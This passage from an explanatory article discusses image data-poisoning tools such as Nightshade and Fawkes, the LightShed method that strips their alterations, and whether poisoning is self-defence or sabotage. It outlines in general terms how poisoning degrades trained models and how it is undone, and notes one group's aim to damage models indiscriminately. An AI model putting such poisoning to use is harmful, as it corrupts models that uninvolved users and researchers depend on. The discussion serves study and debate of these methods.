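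In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, a method that recognises such alterations and largely removes them. They ran the public tools on ordinary pictures, trained a network to reconstruct what the tools had added, and subtracted the result. LightShed almost always detected Nightshade and worked to some extent on tools it had not trained on. The approach closely resembles the adaptive recogniser of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. If anyone can use a tool to protect pictures, anyone can also use it to produce examples for training a network to undo the protection. Cleaning still takes effort, however, so people who scrape pictures and don't clean them remain exposed.

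### Self-defence or sabotage?

Researchers disagree about which side to call the attacker. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use the term for the person who alters a photograph, while noting that the other party is invading someone's privacy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call the alteration a defence and learning from the data an attack.

The argument for poisoning as self-defence is based on consent. Shan and colleagues argue that private citizens need their own tools because companies such as Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs without asking. Data owners change only their own files, and developers who leave those files alone are not harmed. On this view, developers who take the data have chosen the risk.

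Critics reply that an owner can't control who downloads a public file. A poisoned picture may reach a university lab or a medical project as easily as a company that ignores licences, and the people who use the resulting model had no part in the scraping. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that false protection will lead some users to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and they call for laws against invasive face recognition instead. The owner may also be a company that is protecting its lead over competitors more than its users' privacy. Fowl and colleagues had in mind a social media company that alters its users' pictures before showing them, so that competitors cannot train on them, while it trains its own models on the originals.

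Some of these methods are much closer to sabotage than others. Radioactive data barely affects accuracy, and Fawkes is meant to cause errors only in recognising the person who uses it. Nightshade is meant to get developers to pay for licences, but it works as a deterrent only if it damages a model's answers for everyone. Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage models whether or not anyone took their data.
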